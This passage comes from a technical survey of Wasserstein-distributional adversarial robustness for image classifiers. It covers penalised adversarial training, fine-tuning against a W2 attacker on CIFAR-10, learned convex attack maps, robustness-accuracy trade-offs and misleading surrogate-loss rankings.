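Both accuracy columns contain upper bounds, so their difference doesn't bound the true gap in either direction. There is some reason to think the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. Pointwise attacks are mature, and two of the best give nearly the same accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 55.5% and 56.0%. The new search leaves accuracy at 58.5% on the same network at $p=\infty$, so it misses some errors within 8/255 of an image. A search that found them could lower the $W_2$ accuracy further. However,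 the search as written doesn't keep pixel values within their valid range, so some of its points may not be real images, and excluding those points would raise the accuracy.

### Training with a price on distance

To train against a distributional attacker, one has to solve the attacker's problem again after every update of the network, and the shared budget links all the training examples. Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues removed this link in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018) by fixing the price of distance instead of the budget. Their training objective is the average over the data of

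$$\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell((x',y),w)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2\big\},$$

so the attacker can perturb each example separately.

Gradient ascent finds the exact worst case when $\lambda$ is large enough. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the loss adds at most $L$ to the objective's curvature and the penalty subtracts $2\lambda$. When $\lambda>L/2$, the objective is therefore strictly concave and has a single peak.

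*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* points out that this condition is hard to meet for neural networks. Known bounds on the slope of the loss reach the order of a million for standard networks, and its curvature is harder to bound. A penalty large enough to guarantee concavity would keep the perturbed examples so close to the originals that training would hardly differ from ordinary training. The trainer also doesn't know in advance which budget a fixed penalty corresponds to.

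*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui et al., 2022) gives one formula for several existing training methods. One of them, TRADES, penalises a network for changing its output when an attacker moves $x$ to $x'$. Its loss therefore depends on the pair $(x,x')$ and, like prediction-change risk, can't be computed from the distribution of $x'$ alone. For this reason the formula takes the supremum over couplings within the budget, and it includes TRADES as a special case at $p=\infty$.

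When Bai and colleagues introduced their distributional attack in 2023, they noted that researchers who trained networks with distributional objectives still tested them with pointwise attacks. Such tests can't show whether a network resists an attacker who shares the budget across images.

### Fine-tuning against a $W_2$ attacker

In their 2025 paper on training, Bai and colleagues replaced the pointwise attacker in TRADES with a $W_2$ attacker:

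$$\min_w\Big\{\mathbb E\big[L(f_w(x),y)\big]+\beta\sup_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[L(f_w(x),f_w(x'))\big]\Big\},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the couplings whose root-mean-square distance is at most $\varepsilon$. They use two different losses for $L$. The attack uses ReDLR, to save budget, and the network's updates use cross-entropy, because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and gives the network nothing to learn from them.

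Training proceeds in batches of 512 images, but the gradient scale $\Upsilon$ depends on the whole training set and changes with every update. Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random tenth of the data and give each batch $B$ the budget

$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ is the gradient scale within the batch. A batch with gradients twice the usual size gets twice the budget. If the network didn't change between batches, the batch attacks together would stay within the overall budget. On five networks, this shortcut left up to 7 percentage points more accuracy than the full $W_2$ attack, but it was much stronger than a pointwise attack.

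They then fine-tuned the same five robust networks for at most 20 passes through 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The distance is again the largest pixel change, and the budget is 8/255. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning, under attacks with 20 gradient steps:

| Data used for the original training | No attack | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES, 2019) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
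| CIFAR-10 only (2024 network) | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10 and external images | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, first network | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million synthetic images, second network | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

The $W_2$ accuracy rose for every network, by 1 to 10 percentage points. Pointwise accuracy stayed roughly level, rising by 2 to 3 points for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone and falling by 1 to 3 points for the others. Accuracy without an attack fell in every case. These results are the best of several configurations. For the first network with synthetic data, the $W_2$ accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 18.7% to 58.0%, depending on the configuration.

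The attack that produced the $W_2$ figures is also much weaker than the two-stage attack. Le and colleagues ran the two-stage attack on the original versions of both networks with synthetic data and found $W_2$ accuracies of 35.2% and 34.7%, compared with 53.2% and 52.1% in the table. Fine-tuning gained about 4 to 5 points on these networks, far less than the 17 to 18 point gap between the attacks, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold under the stronger attack.

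### Learned attack maps

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* also keeps the penalty weight $\lambda$ fixed, but looks for better attacks when $\lambda$ is too small to guarantee that the penalized loss has a single peak. Gradient ascent from each example then gets stuck on local peaks, and two examples may each reach the peak that would be better for the other.

In one example from the paper, the attack moves $(-1,1)$ to $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(-3.96,-2.00)$. The squared distances add up to about 36.6. Swapping the destinations lowers the total to about 28.0 but gives the same distribution of attacked points, and so the same expected loss. The extra distance is harmless under $W_\infty$ as long as every move stays within $\varepsilon$, but it makes the attack weaker when distance is penalized.

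An attack avoids this waste if reassigning its destinations cannot lower the total squared distance. This property is called cyclical monotonicity, and every optimal attack in the penalised problem has it. If a map's average squared distance exceeds the squared $W_2$ distance by $m$, its penalised value is at least $\lambda m$ below the optimum.

The researchers propose two ways to remove the waste. The first alternates gradient ascent with reassignment. In the reassignment step, each example in a batch may jump to the best point reached by any example, after accounting for distance. The second trains a neural network as the attacker. A map is cyclically monotone exactly when it follows the gradient of a convex function (or a subgradient, where the function has no gradient). The researchers therefore use a network whose output is always convex in its input, and take its gradient as the attack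 map. The title refers to Yann Brenier, who proved a similar result about optimal transport maps.

They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with both methods and tested them with pointwise attacks under a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The last column gives the average accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur, noise and weather effects:

| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack | Corruptions |
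|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | 81.9 |
| Pointwise adversarial | 90.1 | 50.3 | 79.9 |
| Priced distance, separate gradient ascent | 90.1 | 48.9 | 79.2 |
| Priced distance, with reassignment | 91.4 | 54.5 | 83.2 |
| Priced distance, learned convex map | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.8 |

Training with the learned map took about six times as long as pointwise adversarial training. The researchers compared training methods in a simple setup and did not aim for state-of-the-art results; leading RobustBench networks averaged 75.8% at the same budget in the earlier table. The image tests don't include a $W_2$ attack, so they show that training against a distributional attacker can improve pointwise robustness, but they don't measure how well the classifiers resist an attacker with a shared budget.

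### What robustness costs without an attack

In most of these experiments, robust training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Mehrabi and colleagues showed that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy can remain even with unlimited data and an exact solution, so the drop may not be due only to limited data or imperfect optimisation.

Take linear regression in which $y=x\cdot\theta_0+\text{noise}$. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1. For a predictor with weights $\theta$, the standard risk (the expected squared error without an attack) and the $W_2$ risk from the formula given earlier are

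$$\mathrm{SR}(\theta)=\sigma^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2,\qquad \mathrm{AR}(\theta)=\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{SR}(\theta)}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2.$$

The standard risk is lowest at $\theta=\theta_0$. The attacker adds more risk when the weights are larger, so a robust predictor should have smaller weights. Among all weight vectors at a given distance from $\theta_0$, the shortest lies on the line from $\theta_0$ to zero. The best compromises therefore have the form $\theta=c\,\theta_0$ with $c$ between 0 and 1.

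With $\sigma=\|\theta_0\|_2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the risks are:

| $c$ | Standard risk | $W_2$ risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.94 |
| 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.42 reduces the $W_2$ risk but raises the standard risk. Lowering it further raises both. For budgets above about 0.71, the most robust predictor does not depend on the input.

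A pointwise attacker causes a similar but milder trade-off. If the features and noise are Gaussian, the pointwise risk in this example is lowest at $c\approx0.52$, so the best weights are smaller when the attacker's budget is shared across inputs.

The trade-off does not always occur. Mehrabi and colleagues also consider two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and identity covariance, and an attacker who measures distance in the Euclidean norm. In this case, choosing $\theta=\mu$ minimises both the standard error and the $W_2$ error among linear classifiers that compare $x\cdot\theta$ with zero.

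### When the worst-case loss ranks classifiers wrongly

If we could compute the worst-case value of a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy exactly, would a classifier with a lower value also make fewer errors under attack?

Le and colleagues prove that this holds in general only for losses that are the 0-1 loss in disguise. Fix any order $p$ from 1 to infinity. The worst-case loss ranks every pair of classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error rate, for every finite data set and every positive budget, if and only if

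$$\ell=b_y+a\cdot(\text{0-1 loss}),\qquad a>0,$$

where $b_y$ may depend on the label.

The loss must therefore be the same for all correct predictions with a given label. Cross-entropy doesn't satisfy this, because it is lower when a correct prediction is more confident. Suppose one classifier gets every input right with a loss of 0.6, while another has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of the inputs and gets the other 10% wrong with a loss of 1. The second has a lower average loss, 0.19, but a higher error rate. To extend the example to a positive budget, the proof places the data points far apart and keeps each classifier constant around each point. Then the attacker can't change the outcome at $p=\infty$ and can change it for only a tiny share of the data at finite $p$.

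Their second theorem shows that the reversal can be almost as large as possible. Here is a version for $p=\infty$ with two classes. All the data have the same label, with 90% at 0 and 10% at $3\varepsilon$. Classifier A is wrong only at the point $\varepsilon$, where its cross-entropy is 0.70, and has a loss of 0.01 everywhere else. Classifier B gives the right label a probability just above one half everywhere, for a loss of 0.69. The attacker can move the inputs at 0 to $\varepsilon$, but can't bring the others there:

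| Classifier | Worst-case cross-entropy | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.9\times0.70+0.1\times0.01=0.631$ | 0.9 |
| B | 0.690 | 0 |

A has lower cross-entropy than B, even though A is wrong 90% of the time under attack and B is never wrong. For finite $p$, one can put all the data at 0 and have A err at distance $\varepsilon/0.9^{1/p}$, so that the budget is exactly enough to move 90% of the mass there.

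The construction works for any loss that is lower on the most confident correct predictions than on any error, but at least as high on barely correct predictions as on the mildest errors. The hinge, logistic and DLR losses meet these conditions, as does the $\rho$-margin loss, which is adversarially consistent for every distribution. The construction doesn't contradict that consistency, because consistency concerns classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum, not how the loss ranks two classifiers that are both far from it.

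At $p=\infty$, the distributional and pointwise risks are equal for any Borel loss, including cross-entropy. In the example, both cross-entropy risks are 0.631 for A and 0.690 for B, so both give the same wrong ranking. Equality of the two risks therefore doesn't make a loss a good measure of robustness.

Le and colleagues also found reversals among trained networks when they compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight others, using the points from their search. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at $p=1$, 2 and $\infty$. These losses are maxima over the points found, not over the whole ball, so they illustrate the reversal but don't prove it for the exact risks.

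With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy as high as $\log10\approx2.30$, while a wrong one can have a cross-entropy as low as $\log2\approx0.69$. One network can therefore have a lower loss than another on the same image and still be the one that mislabels it, and the researchers found unmodified test images where this happened. Their own attack uses gradients of the network's scores only to find candidate points, and counts errors to allocate the mass.
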